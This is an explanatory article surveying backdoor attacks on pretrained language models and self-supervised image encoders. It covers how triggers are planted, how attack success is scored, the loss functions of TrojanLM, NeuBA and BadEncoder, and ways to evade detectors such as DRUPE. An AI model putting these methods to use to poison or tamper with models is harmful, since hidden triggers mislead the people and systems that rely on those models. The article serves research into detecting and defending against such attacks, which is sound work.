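# Backdoor attacks on pretrained language models and self-supervised image encoders

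## Pretrained models, triggers and how attacks are scored

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, a film-review classifier with a backdoor might sort ordinary reviews into positive and negative as well as one without a backdoor, but mark every review that contains a certain rare word as positive. The rare word is the trigger, and "positive" is the target, the class or behaviour that the attacker wants triggered inputs to produce. In images, the trigger is typically a small patch or a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

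Many people who build on machine learning adapt a pretrained model to their own task instead of training a large model from scratch. A larger organisation has trained the pretrained model once, on a great deal of unlabelled text or images. An attacker who plants a backdoor in that model may therefore affect many systems without accessing any of them directly.

### Pretraining and reuse

Supervised learning needs a label for every training example, and people usually have to supply the labels. Self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the data itself. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a common method in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model receives part of the data and learns to produce the rest.

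Pretraining on text has two main versions. In masked-word prediction, which the BERT family uses, training blanks out a word ("the cat sat on the ___") and the model assigns a probability to every word that could fill the gap. In next-word prediction, which the GPT family uses, the model is given only the words so far and assigns probabilities to the next one. In both versions, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty.

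Language-model pretraining is thus also self-supervised, so the term does not distinguish language models from image encoders. It is more useful to compare models by whether they process text or images, and by whether they generate text, which lets a user prompt them, or produce only features, as encoders do.

An encoder $f$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called the features of $x$. The user adds a downstream model $g$, often a small classifier, that maps the features to an answer, so the whole system computes $g(f(x))$. In *BadEncoder*, for instance, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) pretrained an encoder on 50,000 small photographs with the labels removed, then trained classifiers with two hidden layers on its features, including one for traffic signs. A masked-word model can serve as a text encoder in the same way.

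Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task. Partial fine-tuning freezes $f$ and trains only the added layers, while full fine-tuning updates all the weights. With partial fine-tuning, any backdoor in $f$ carries over unaltered into the new system.

### How contrastive learning trains an image encoder

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and, usually, dissimilar features to different images. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple version of this method.

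SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each of the $2N$ views into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps the features to a vector $z$. For any view $i$, the other view $j$ of the same image is the positive. The remaining $2(N-1)$ views are negatives. With the largest batch that Chen and colleagues tried, 8,192 images, each positive competes with 16,382 negatives. The loss for the pair is

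$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The numerator grows as the two views of one image become more similar. The denominator adds up the same quantity for the positive and all the negatives, so the fraction behaves like the probability of picking the true partner out of the batch. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A smaller temperature $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8 and the only two negatives have similarities 0.2 and 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, the fraction is about 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is above 0.99 and the loss is close to 0.

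This is the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, derived as the ordinary classification penalty for finding one positive among $N$ samples. The negatives have a definite job. If the loss rewarded only closeness, an encoder could satisfy it by giving every image identical features, a failure that *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) calls representation collapse. (Some related methods, such as BYOL, drop the negatives and avoid collapse by other means.)

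After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps $f$. Chen and colleagues tested their encoder by training a linear classifier on its frozen features. Their best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 76.5%. This matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained with labels. Newer methods have followed, but *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes InfoNCE as widely used and this pretrain-then-adapt procedure as standard.

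SimCLR trains an encoder to match two views of the same photograph, and the encoder can use anything the views have in common. Two crops tend to share the same mix of colours, so an encoder can match them on colour alone and learn little about the objects in them. Chen and colleagues concluded that colour distortion was needed to prevent this. An attacker who can add images to the training set can give the encoder another shared feature to match, by including a trigger that survives the cropping and recolouring.

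### What counts as a backdoor

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, describe an attacker who wants the combined system to assign the target class $t$ to any triggered input and the correct class to any clean one. Classifying clean inputs correctly hides the backdoor from a user who tests the model on ordinary data.

An adversarial example differs from a backdoor in that the attacker leaves training alone and searches for a change to an input that fools the finished model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares such inputs to bugs in a clean model, whereas an attacker puts in a backdoor deliberately and can design it freely. However, some adversarial patterns are universal, meaning that one pattern fools a clean model on many images. A user who came across such a pattern could not tell from the model's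 answers alone whether anyone had planted it.

Prompt injection requires no change to a model's weights, unlike a backdoor, which is in the weights before anyone uses the model. An attacker writes instructions into text that a language model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of its developer's. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel.

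Backdoor research on neural networks started with supervised image classifiers, and Vassilev and colleagues credit Gu and colleagues with the first attack of this kind. In Gu and colleagues' simplest experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. They added the pixel to some training images, changed those images' labels to a target digit, and trained the network on the altered and clean images together. Across all 90 pairs of true and target digits, the network gave at most 0.09% of triggered images a label other than the target, and its error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

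The next experiment used American street signs and a trigger the size of a sticky note. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor.

Their last experiment most closely resembles the use of pretrained models. They kept the feature-extracting layers of a backdoored network for American signs and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network built the same way from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the trigger still reduced accuracy after retraining, though far less than before.

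The attacks described so far relied on labels that the attacker could change. Self-supervised pretraining has no labels, so an attack on an encoder changes its features instead. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) stamped a trigger on 1,024 random photographs and measured how similar their features were. The average cosine similarity was 0.29 in a clean encoder and 0.99 in a backdoored one. The trigger had moved photographs of different things to nearly the same point, close to the features of the attacker's target. A downstream classifier will then tend to give them all the target's label, even if it was trained only on clean data.

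### Two routes to a backdoor

In weight tampering, the attacker retrains or edits a model and then distributes it. TrojanLM does this to language models and BadEncoder to image encoders. The attacker may be the original provider or someone who downloads a clean model and republishes an altered copy. Either way, they have complete control of the weights and the training procedure, but no control over what happens after the model is distributed. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the user's downstream data or influence the training of $g$, but has a clean encoder, a set of unlabelled images (not necessarily from the original training data), and at least one picture of the target class.

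In data poisoning, the attacker only adds altered examples to data on which someone else trains. CTRL, an attack on contrastive learning, works this way. Li, Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the model nor the contrastive method and has only a small number of target-class images resembling the training data. In their main experiments, the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, is 1%. Attackers can most obviously poison language models through the open web, from which developers scrape much of their pretraining text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also lists two later stages, instruction tuning and training on human feedback, as points of attack.

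Papers do not distinguish consistently between data poisoning and weight tampering. Gu and colleagues poisoned a training set, but they also ran the training, so their attack counts as weight tampering under the definitions used here. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, classifies five attacks as data poisoning although it gives the attacker full control over training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sensibly records, for each attack, whether the attacker trained the model or only supplied data. The distinction matters because a high success rate for an attacker who controls training is weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve by planting poisoned data on web pages.

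### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and chance

Almost every paper reports the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

For example, a test set might contain 1,000 photographs, 100 in each of ten classes, with "truck" as the target class. A backdoored classifier that labels 920 of the unmodified photographs correctly has a clean accuracy of 92%. If it labels 950 of the photographs "truck" when all 1,000 carry the trigger, its ASR is 95%. If a classifier without the backdoor scores 93% on the unmodified photographs, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by one percentage point, which few users would notice.

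A perfect classifier with no backdoor, whose answers do not depend on the trigger, still labels the 100 real trucks as trucks, so its ASR is 10%. A classifier that guesses at random also gets about 10%. An ASR of 10% in a balanced ten-class test is therefore not evidence of a backdoor.

One remedy is to leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, as in the label flip rate that Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, describe for text classification. That brings the perfect classifier down to zero, though the random guesser stays at 10%. The more general remedy is to run the same triggered inputs through a system built on a clean encoder. Jia and colleagues did this for encoders pretrained on the same photographs:

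| Downstream task | Classes | ASR with clean encoder | ASR with backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| Photographs (STL10) | 10 | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 37.53% | 99.14% |

The house-number baseline is high because the target, the digit one, is also the most common class in an unbalanced dataset. A middling ASR therefore has to be judged against the baseline. Li, Pang and colleagues report an ASR of 42.4% for one attack on a 100-class image task, where guessing would give about 1%, so the trigger clearly has an effect. On Jia and colleagues' house-number task, the same ASR would be less than five points above a clean encoder's.

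An encoder also has no single ASR, because the figure depends on the downstream task. Feng and colleagues built a backdoored encoder whose target was an image of the digit one. The ASR was 100% on house numbers. They give no ASR for the same backdoored encoder on photographs and traffic signs, because neither task has a class for the digit.

### Scoring models that write text

A model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as success. The experimenter can search for the target if it is a set phrase, such as a refusal, or measure the share of outputs that a toxicity classifier flags if the attacker wants toxic language. For jailbreaking, where the trigger is meant to switch off a model's safety training, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any non-refusal of a harmful request as a success. This rule is generous, since a useless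 answer would presumably also count. Clean accuracy also needs substitutes. Cheng and colleagues list exact matches with the right answer for question answering and a score based on overlap with a reference text for translation.

When an attack aims to produce garbled output, researchers measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average per-word penalty described earlier, so a perplexity of 100 means that each word was about as hard to predict as a draw from 100 equally likely words. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) counts a response as gibberish if its perplexity exceeds 100, and reports the percentage of such responses with and without the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) instead reports how much average perplexity rises when the trigger is present.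 Both measures are reasonable, but converting one into the other requires the underlying outputs.

Baselines vary even more for language models than for images. Li, Huang and colleagues scored several language models before planting any backdoors. On two-class sentiment, Llama-2-7B already gave the attacker's target answer 52.15% of the time, about what chance would produce. On targeted refusal, it did so 0.30% of the time. Mistral-7B, which had weak safety training, complied with 83.21% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

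After a BadNets-style attack, Mistral-7B complied with 89.80% of triggered requests, under seven points more than the original model. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's compliance was about 32 points lower, at 57.92%, because the attacker's fine-tuning had also made it refuse untriggered requests more often. Comparing the triggered score with the untriggered score measures how much the trigger controls the model, while comparing it with the original model's score measures how much harm the attacker has added. The two comparisons give nearly the same answer on Llama-2-13B, where the same attack raised compliance with triggered requests from 15.79% to 90.91%.

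## Changing the weights of a model before release

The main difficulty in tampering with a model's weights is that users will usually train the released model further on clean data, which may overwrite the backdoor. This was a serious problem for attacks on language models around 2020, because people who adapted BERT and similar models usually retrained all the weights.

### Allowing for the user's training

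Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built the user's training into the attacker's objective. Let $\theta$ be the weights that the attacker releases and $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ the weights after the user has fine-tuned them. The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ is low when the model gives triggered texts the attacker's label. The attacker looks for

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

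Testing a single candidate exactly would take a whole fine-tuning run, so Kurita and colleagues considered only the first step of that run. If the user's loss is $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, the first step changes the backdoor loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)$$

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and learning the user's task also strengthens the backdoor. When the product is negative, the user's training weakens it. With a product of −2 and a learning rate of 0.01, for instance, the backdoor loss rises by about 0.02 in one step. The attacker therefore trains on the backdoor loss plus a penalty for conflict between the gradients:

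$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\nabla \mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\right)$$

To compute the penalty, the attacker needs an estimate of the user's loss. If the user trains on a public dataset, the attacker can use the same one. Otherwise the attacker has to use one from a similar task.

Kurita and colleagues also edited the triggers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input. They chose rare strings such as "cf" and "tq" as triggers because fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that seldom occurs in the user's data. Before training started, they replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words associated with the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews.

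They then fine-tuned all of BERT's weights on three tasks. In sentiment classification, the combined method had a label flip rate of 100%, compared with 4.2% for a clean model, whether the attacker had the user's dataset or only reviews from another site. Ordinary poisoning, without the penalty or the edited embeddings, did as well in three of the four settings. In the fourth, where the attacker had only film reviews from IMDb, its label flip rate was 14.5% and it cut accuracy from 92.9% to 83.1%. The penalty and edited embeddings therefore help mainly when the attacker's data is a poor match for the user's.

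The combined method was less effective on spam, flipping only 57.8% of labels even with the user's own dataset, perhaps because spam contains many other signs that it is spam. A higher learning rate also weakened the attack, reducing the flip rate on sentiment from 100% to 65.0%, but it lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

Kurita and colleagues also tested meaningful triggers, the names of five technology companies including Airbnb and Nvidia, and the flip rate was again 100%. A company could in principle use such a model to have reviews that mention it classified as favourable.

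Kurita and colleagues also proposed that users check a model by inserting each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and looking for rare words that flip the label unusually often. The check exposed the triggers in the sentiment and offensive-language models, but less clearly in the spam model. They expected that detecting triggers made of several words would take a better test, and an attack with such triggers appeared within months.

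### TrojanLM's word combinations

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes TrojanLM, an attack whose trigger can be two ordinary words that occur together, such as "frozen" and "forest". A string like "cf" looks out of place to a reader, and a single common word would often set off the backdoor by accident. A pair of common words avoids both problems if neither word sets off the backdoor by itself.

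The attacker first needs natural sentences that contain the pair of words. To generate them, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on two million pairs of neighbouring sentences from web pages. The model learned to write one sentence of each pair, given the other as context and a few words from the missing sentence as keywords. In the paper's example, the model receives a remark about a popular Netflix series and the keywords "Alice" and "Bob", and writes a sentence describing Alice's boyfriend Bob as a great fit for the series. The attacker inserts such a sentence into a clean text and pairs the result with the desired output.

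Training on these texts alone does not make the backdoor depend on both trigger words. After such training, BERT correctly classified only 57% of texts that contained just one word of a noun-and-verb pair, and XLNet, another language model, only 20%. Attackers can fix this with negative training. For every sentence with both words, they add two correctly labeled sentences that contain one word each. This raised accuracy on the one-word texts to 94% for BERT and 98% for XLNet.

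To insert the backdoor, the attacker joins the language model $f$ to a stand-in classifier $g$ and trains the two together. Let $\mathcal{L}_c$ be the loss on clean texts, $\mathcal{L}_t$ the loss on triggered texts and $\eta$ the learning rate. Each step updates the two sets of weights differently:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal{L}_c + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal{L}_t\right), \qquad \theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_g}\mathcal{L}_c$$

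The language model learns from both clean and triggered texts, with the triggered texts counting four times as much by default ($\alpha = 4$). The stand-in classifier learns only from clean texts, as the user's classifier will. If it also learned from triggered texts, it could hold part of the backdoor, which would be lost when the attacker discards the stand-in before release.

### What TrojanLM achieved

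Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on toxic-comment classification, question answering and text completion. They assumed that the attacker had a small share of the user's data, such as 2.5%, but did not know what classifier the user would add or how much of the model the user would retrain. These are the success rates for a selection of the settings:

| Task | Model | Fine-tuning | One noun | Noun and verb | Noun and adjective |
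|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign comment marked toxic | BERT | Partial | 99.3% | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| Benign comment marked toxic | BERT | Full | 95.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Answer taken from trigger sentence | BERT | Full | 83.0% | 92.5% | 87.9% |
| Answer taken from trigger sentence | XLNet | Full | 78.8% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Toxic continuation | GPT-2 | Partial | 97.0% | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Toxic continuation | GPT-2 | Full | 73.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |

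In toxicity classification, the ASR was above 85% in every setting, including those with XLNet and those in which the trigger made toxic comments pass as benign. Performance on clean inputs hardly changed. The AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random benign one, was between 0.979 and 0.983, compared with 0.984 for clean models. Full fine-tuning reduced the ASR by at most 4.4 points more than partial fine-tuning did.

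For question answering, the model had to pick the answer out of a paragraph, and the attack succeeded if the model picked words from the inserted sentence. When the attacker had data from the user's task, the backdoored BERT models gave exactly the right answer on clean paragraphs 79.3% to 79.6% of the time, compared with 80.1% for a clean model. When the attacker had to use questions about news articles instead, the ASR stayed above 95%, but exact matches fell to between 58% and 60%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues count this as successful transfer, but a user who compared the model with an ordinary BERT would probably have rejected it.

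The text-completion backdoor weakened most under full fine-tuning. With a single noun as the trigger, the share of toxic continuations dropped from 97.0% to 73.7%. Clean prompts led to toxic continuations at most 4.2% of the time after partial fine-tuning and at most 0.5% after full fine-tuning.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues credit much of this to the generated sentences, which they compared with an attack that inserted the trigger words at random positions. When the trigger was a single noun meant to make BERT mark benign comments as toxic, random insertion succeeded 49.0% of the time and generated sentences 99.3%. With pairs of words the advantage was smaller, and it disappeared when the attack aimed to make BERT mark toxic comments as benign.

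They also asked crowdworkers to rate the fluency of sentences from 1 to 5. The generated sentences averaged 3.84, real sentences from the web 3.77, and ordinary GPT-2 output 3.67. Individual ratings varied so widely (a standard deviation of about 1.2) that the first two scores are effectively tied. The test was also easier than the attack, because its keywords came from the real next sentence and so already suited the context, whereas an attacker has to insert a pair of keywords chosen in advance. In one of the paper's examples, which uses "clear" and "potato" in a passage about the Super Bowl, a former quarterback says that nothing will be clear "until we see the potato in the uniform".

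In a second study, the workers judged comments and answers with and without the trigger sentence. The trigger changed 16% of their toxicity judgements and 21% of their judgements about the answers. Some of the attack's successes in those two tasks may therefore reflect a real change in the text's meaning, which should also affect a clean model's output.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues adapted two defences from image research to text, and both did poorly. STRIP blends an input with other texts and flags it if the model's confidence stays suspiciously high, which suggests that a trigger dominates the blend. Set to flag 5% of clean inputs, it caught 90% to 95% of non-toxic comments with scattered trigger words on BERT, but only 44% to 56% of those with TrojanLM sentences. On XLNet, it caught more of the TrojanLM inputs than of those with scattered words in four of six settings. Neural Cleanse,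 a form of trigger inversion, searched for an embedding that would push texts from one class to the other. For noun-and-verb triggers on BERT, it came close to the real trigger words in 75% of cases when the attacker had scattered them, but in only 19% when TrojanLM had put them into sentences.

The models in these experiments are now of historical interest. Users often prompt current language models directly, without adding a classifier, and benchmarks such as BackdoorLLM now test for triggered refusals and jailbreaks. Text completion is the closest of TrojanLM's three tasks to direct prompting.

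### Fixing the features and leaving the label open

An attacker using TrojanLM has to know the user's task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried to loosen this requirement by training one BERT model for two possible tasks, toxicity classification and question answering, with a stand-in for each. Under partial fine-tuning, the ASR for question answering was still 93% to 97%. The ASR for getting benign comments classified as toxic was only 44% to 50%, down from at least 94% in the single-task version. For getting toxic comments classified as benign, it fell to 53% in one of the three settings. The researchers suspect an inherent trade-off between tasks.

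Two attacks from 2021 did without a task. The user's classifier sees only the features that the pretrained model gives it, so an attacker can fix those features and let the label fall where it may. In NeuBA, by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, the backdoored model $f'$ maps every input with trigger $t$ to one chosen vector:

$$f'(x \oplus t) = v_t \quad \text{for every input } x$$

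The symbol $\oplus$ means adding the trigger to the input. Any classifier $g$ the user trains then outputs $g(v_t)$ on a triggered input, regardless of $x$. The attacker trains on the ordinary pretraining loss plus a term that pulls the representation of each triggered input towards its trigger's vector. NeuBA uses six triggers with vectors far apart, so that every class is likely to have a trigger. The attacker tries each trigger on the finished system to find out which class it produces.

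Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, used much the same approach, with two copies of BERT. One copy stays frozen as a reference, and the other learns to match its outputs on clean text. On text containing a trigger, the second copy learns to output a fixed vector at the position that classifiers use, and to match the reference at every other position.

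Shen and colleagues chose their vectors more carefully, so that different triggers would lead to different classes. A linear classifier scores a vector $v$ as $Wv + b$, so it scores the opposite vector as $-Wv + b$. If $b$ is small, the two vectors get opposite answers in a two-class task. For tasks with more classes, they divided the features into three blocks and set each block to all 1s or all −1s, which gives eight vectors. On average, the eight triggers reached 95% of the classes in a four-class news task and 68% in a nine-class task. Sixteen triggers raised the nine-class figure to 82%.

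The two papers report very different success rates for NeuBA. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues report between 91.9% and 100% on three text tasks, and 100% on three image tasks with the networks VGGNet and ViT, all after full fine-tuning. But every task had only two classes, and the figures are for the best trigger for each label. Shen and colleagues tested the NeuBA model released by its creators and found that one of the six triggers succeeded 98.7% of the time and the others between 6.5% and 29.8%. Their own method averaged 78.3% over the same triggers. An attacker who can try all the triggers needs only one good one per class, so the higher figures are fair as a worst case, but they overstate the reliability of a typical trigger.

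Shen and colleagues preferred to measure an attack by how many times they had to insert a trigger before the label flipped. They compared their attack with Kurita and colleagues' method, which they trained on short film reviews. Both attacks needed one insertion on those reviews. On abusive tweets, a task the older attack had not been trained for, the older attack needed 6.3 insertions on average and the newer one 1.1. Both needed more on spam, where the newer attack averaged five or six insertions and the older one about nine.

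It is less clear what makes a trigger survive fine-tuning. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that triggers which also occurred in the user's training data worked much less well, with success below 20% on spam. Shen and colleagues used common words as triggers and found that "the" still flipped labels after 1.7 insertions on average, although it occurred 40,124 times in the fine-tuning reviews. "Great" needed 8.4 insertions and "bad" 14.8. Their explanation is that sentiment training mostly changes the words that carry sentiment. They had also inserted each trigger five times per text when planting the backdoor, and the resulting model did not respond to the few occurrences of "the" in a normal review. Fine-tuning on enough data (512,000 reviews) neutralised the attack completely.

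Shen and colleagues also located the backdoor within the model. Replacing the backdoored model's embeddings with a clean model's barely changed its output for triggered text, and a clean model given the backdoored embeddings showed no backdoor. The backdoor is therefore in the later layers, where the position that classifiers read gives unusual weight to the trigger. A user who inspected only the word embeddings would miss it, whereas Kurita and colleagues' attack rewrites the embeddings of its triggers. To test whether a public repository would stop such a model, Shen and colleagues uploaded theirs to Hugging Face and stated plainly that it contained a backdoor. They were able to publish it freely, and Hugging Face confirmed the threat.

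### BadEncoder and its reference image

BadEncoder needs less information than TrojanLM, because a picture of the target class, the reference image, takes the place of data from the user's task. It also gives more control than NeuBA, because the attacker chooses the target class in advance. Jia and colleagues start from a copy $f'$ of a clean encoder $f$ and train the copy on three terms. For one reference image $r$ and one trigger $e$, with $s$ for cosine similarity and averages over the attacker's unlabelled images $x$, the terms are

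$$L_0 = -\,\underset{x}{\mathrm{avg}}\; s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\,\underset{x}{\mathrm{avg}}\; s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

The attacker minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both set to 1 by default. $L_0$ makes the features of any image with the trigger resemble those of the reference image. $L_1$ keeps the reference image's features close to those the clean encoder produces, since $L_0$ would be useless if they drifted to a part of the feature space that no longer corresponded to "truck". $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images, which preserves clean accuracy.

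Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, using the ten-class photograph task with "truck" as the target. Removing $L_0$ reduced the ASR from 99.7% to 9.5%, about chance, and removing $L_1$ reduced it to 59.2%. Removing $L_2$ reduced clean accuracy from 76% to 50%. It also reduced the ASR to 9.1%, because the weakened classifier no longer recognised the reference image as a truck.

The attack depends heavily on the downstream classifier recognizing the attacker's picture correctly. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks from the internet. The first gave an attack success rate of 99.7%, the second 11.6% and the third 0.2%. The classifier had misclassified the second and third pictures, so it misclassified triggered images in the same way. An attacker with no access to the user's classifier cannot be sure which picture will work. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so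 one good picture in the set was enough.

A single encoder can also carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues attacked traffic signs, photographs and house numbers at once, using a different coloured square for each, with success rates of 93.4%, 100% and 100%. When the attacker's unlabelled images were 10,000 photographs of food, which were unlike the encoder's training data, the ASR was 98.2% on photographs and 93.3% on traffic signs, but only 84.8% on house numbers.

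Jia and colleagues had trained these small encoders themselves. They then attacked two published encoders: Google's SimCLR encoder, trained on ImageNet, and OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP also has a text encoder, and can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a truck". Jia and colleagues did not change the text encoder. The figures in brackets are for a clean encoder with the same triggered images.

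| System | Traffic signs | Photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google encoder, trained classifier | 98.9% (5.5%) | 99.99% (10.2%) | 99.9% (32.3%) |
| CLIP, trained classifier | 99.3% (5.4%) | 99.8% (10.0%) | 99.99% (20.8%) |
| CLIP, no further training | 99.8% (2.0%) | 99.96% (10.1%) | 100% (53.6%) |

The last figure for house numbers means little, because CLIP without further training read only 11.7% of clean house numbers correctly, barely better than guessing. The other figures are strong evidence that weight tampering works on encoders of this size, under conditions that favoured the attacker. The trigger was an easily visible white square covering about 5% of the image, and the encoder stayed frozen after release in all these experiments. Clean accuracy never fell by as much as two points, and it sometimes rose.

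### Making triggered features look ordinary

Jia and colleagues' own tests suggested that BadEncoder was hard to detect. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored classifiers anomaly scores from 1.25 to 1.94, below its threshold of 2, and a second detector did no better than guessing. Both tests examined the classifier's outputs, but the backdoor is easier to see in the encoder's features, because $L_0$ pulls the features of every triggered image towards the same point. This leads to the similarity of 0.99 that Feng and colleagues measured, and defenders can look for such high similarity.

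In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), Tao, Wang and colleagues observed that earlier attacks left triggered images tightly clustered and far from clean ones in feature space. Their attack, DRUPE, brings the distributions of triggered and clean images closer together and spreads out the triggered images, so that a triggered image no longer stands out by its position or its similarity to other triggered images.

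This made detection harder, though not permanently. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes a small test on traffic-sign classifiers built on DRUPE encoders. An existing detector, MMBD, was right 4% of the time, and an improved version was right 60% of the time. That is still too low to rely on, but it shows that features that blend in with clean data can leave other traces.

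Other attacks change the trigger as well as the weights. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) first optimises the trigger until a clean model gives triggered images features like those of the target class, and only then trains the backdoor. The reasoning is that fine-tuning cannot easily erase a resemblance that existed before the backdoor. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* (2025) replaces BadEncoder's conspicuous square with a faint trigger. Faint triggers from supervised learning work poorly on self-supervised encoders because they resemble the alterations that self-supervised training makes to every image, so this attack optimises its trigger to differ from those alterations. BadVision extends encoder backdoors to models that read both images and text.

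### Text and images compared

In both domains, the attacker changes the features of triggered inputs so that the user's classifier will mislabel them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain why this usually works. Their training moves the features of a triggered text closer to the average features of the target class. If the classifier is simple enough that inputs with similar features get similar outputs, a condition they call pseudo-linearity, the text will probably receive the target label. BadEncoder relies on the same condition. Its downstream classifiers had two hidden layers, and CLIP without further training just picks the phrase whose features are most similar to the image's. A user could add a more complex classifier to try to prevent the attack, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that such classifiers are hard to train on the small datasets for which people use pretrained models.

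The two failed trucks show a limit of this explanation. The attack moved triggered images towards the reference picture, as intended, but the user's classifier had learned a boundary elsewhere. NeuBA and the attack by Shen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by using many vectors and checking later which label each one gets.

The backdoors may also lie in different layers in language and image models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues planted NeuBA in BERT and VGGNet, then reset the top layer of each before fine-tuning. This cut the attack's success rate on spam detection in BERT from above 90% to 26.7% for one label and 1.9% for the other, but made almost no difference in VGGNet. They conclude that the backdoor was mainly near the output in BERT but not in VGGNet. They tested only one network of each kind, so the difference could come from the architecture rather than the type of data.

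BadEncoder's 99% comes from a frozen encoder and TrojanLM's 73.7% in text completion from a model whose weights had all changed, so the two figures do not show that images are easier to attack. For a long time the best evidence on fully fine-tuned image models was NeuBA's perfect score. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) retested NeuBA on ResNet-50, with harder tasks and a change of domain between pretraining and use. On aerial photographs the fine-tuned model misclassified 12.7% of triggered images, but it also misclassified 12.3% of clean ones, so the trigger had almost no effect. On tumour images the two rates were 15.7% and 15.6%. Part of the reason may be batch normalisation, a component of ResNet that rescales features during training. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had already noticed that with this component, all of NeuBA's triggers tended to produce the same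 class.

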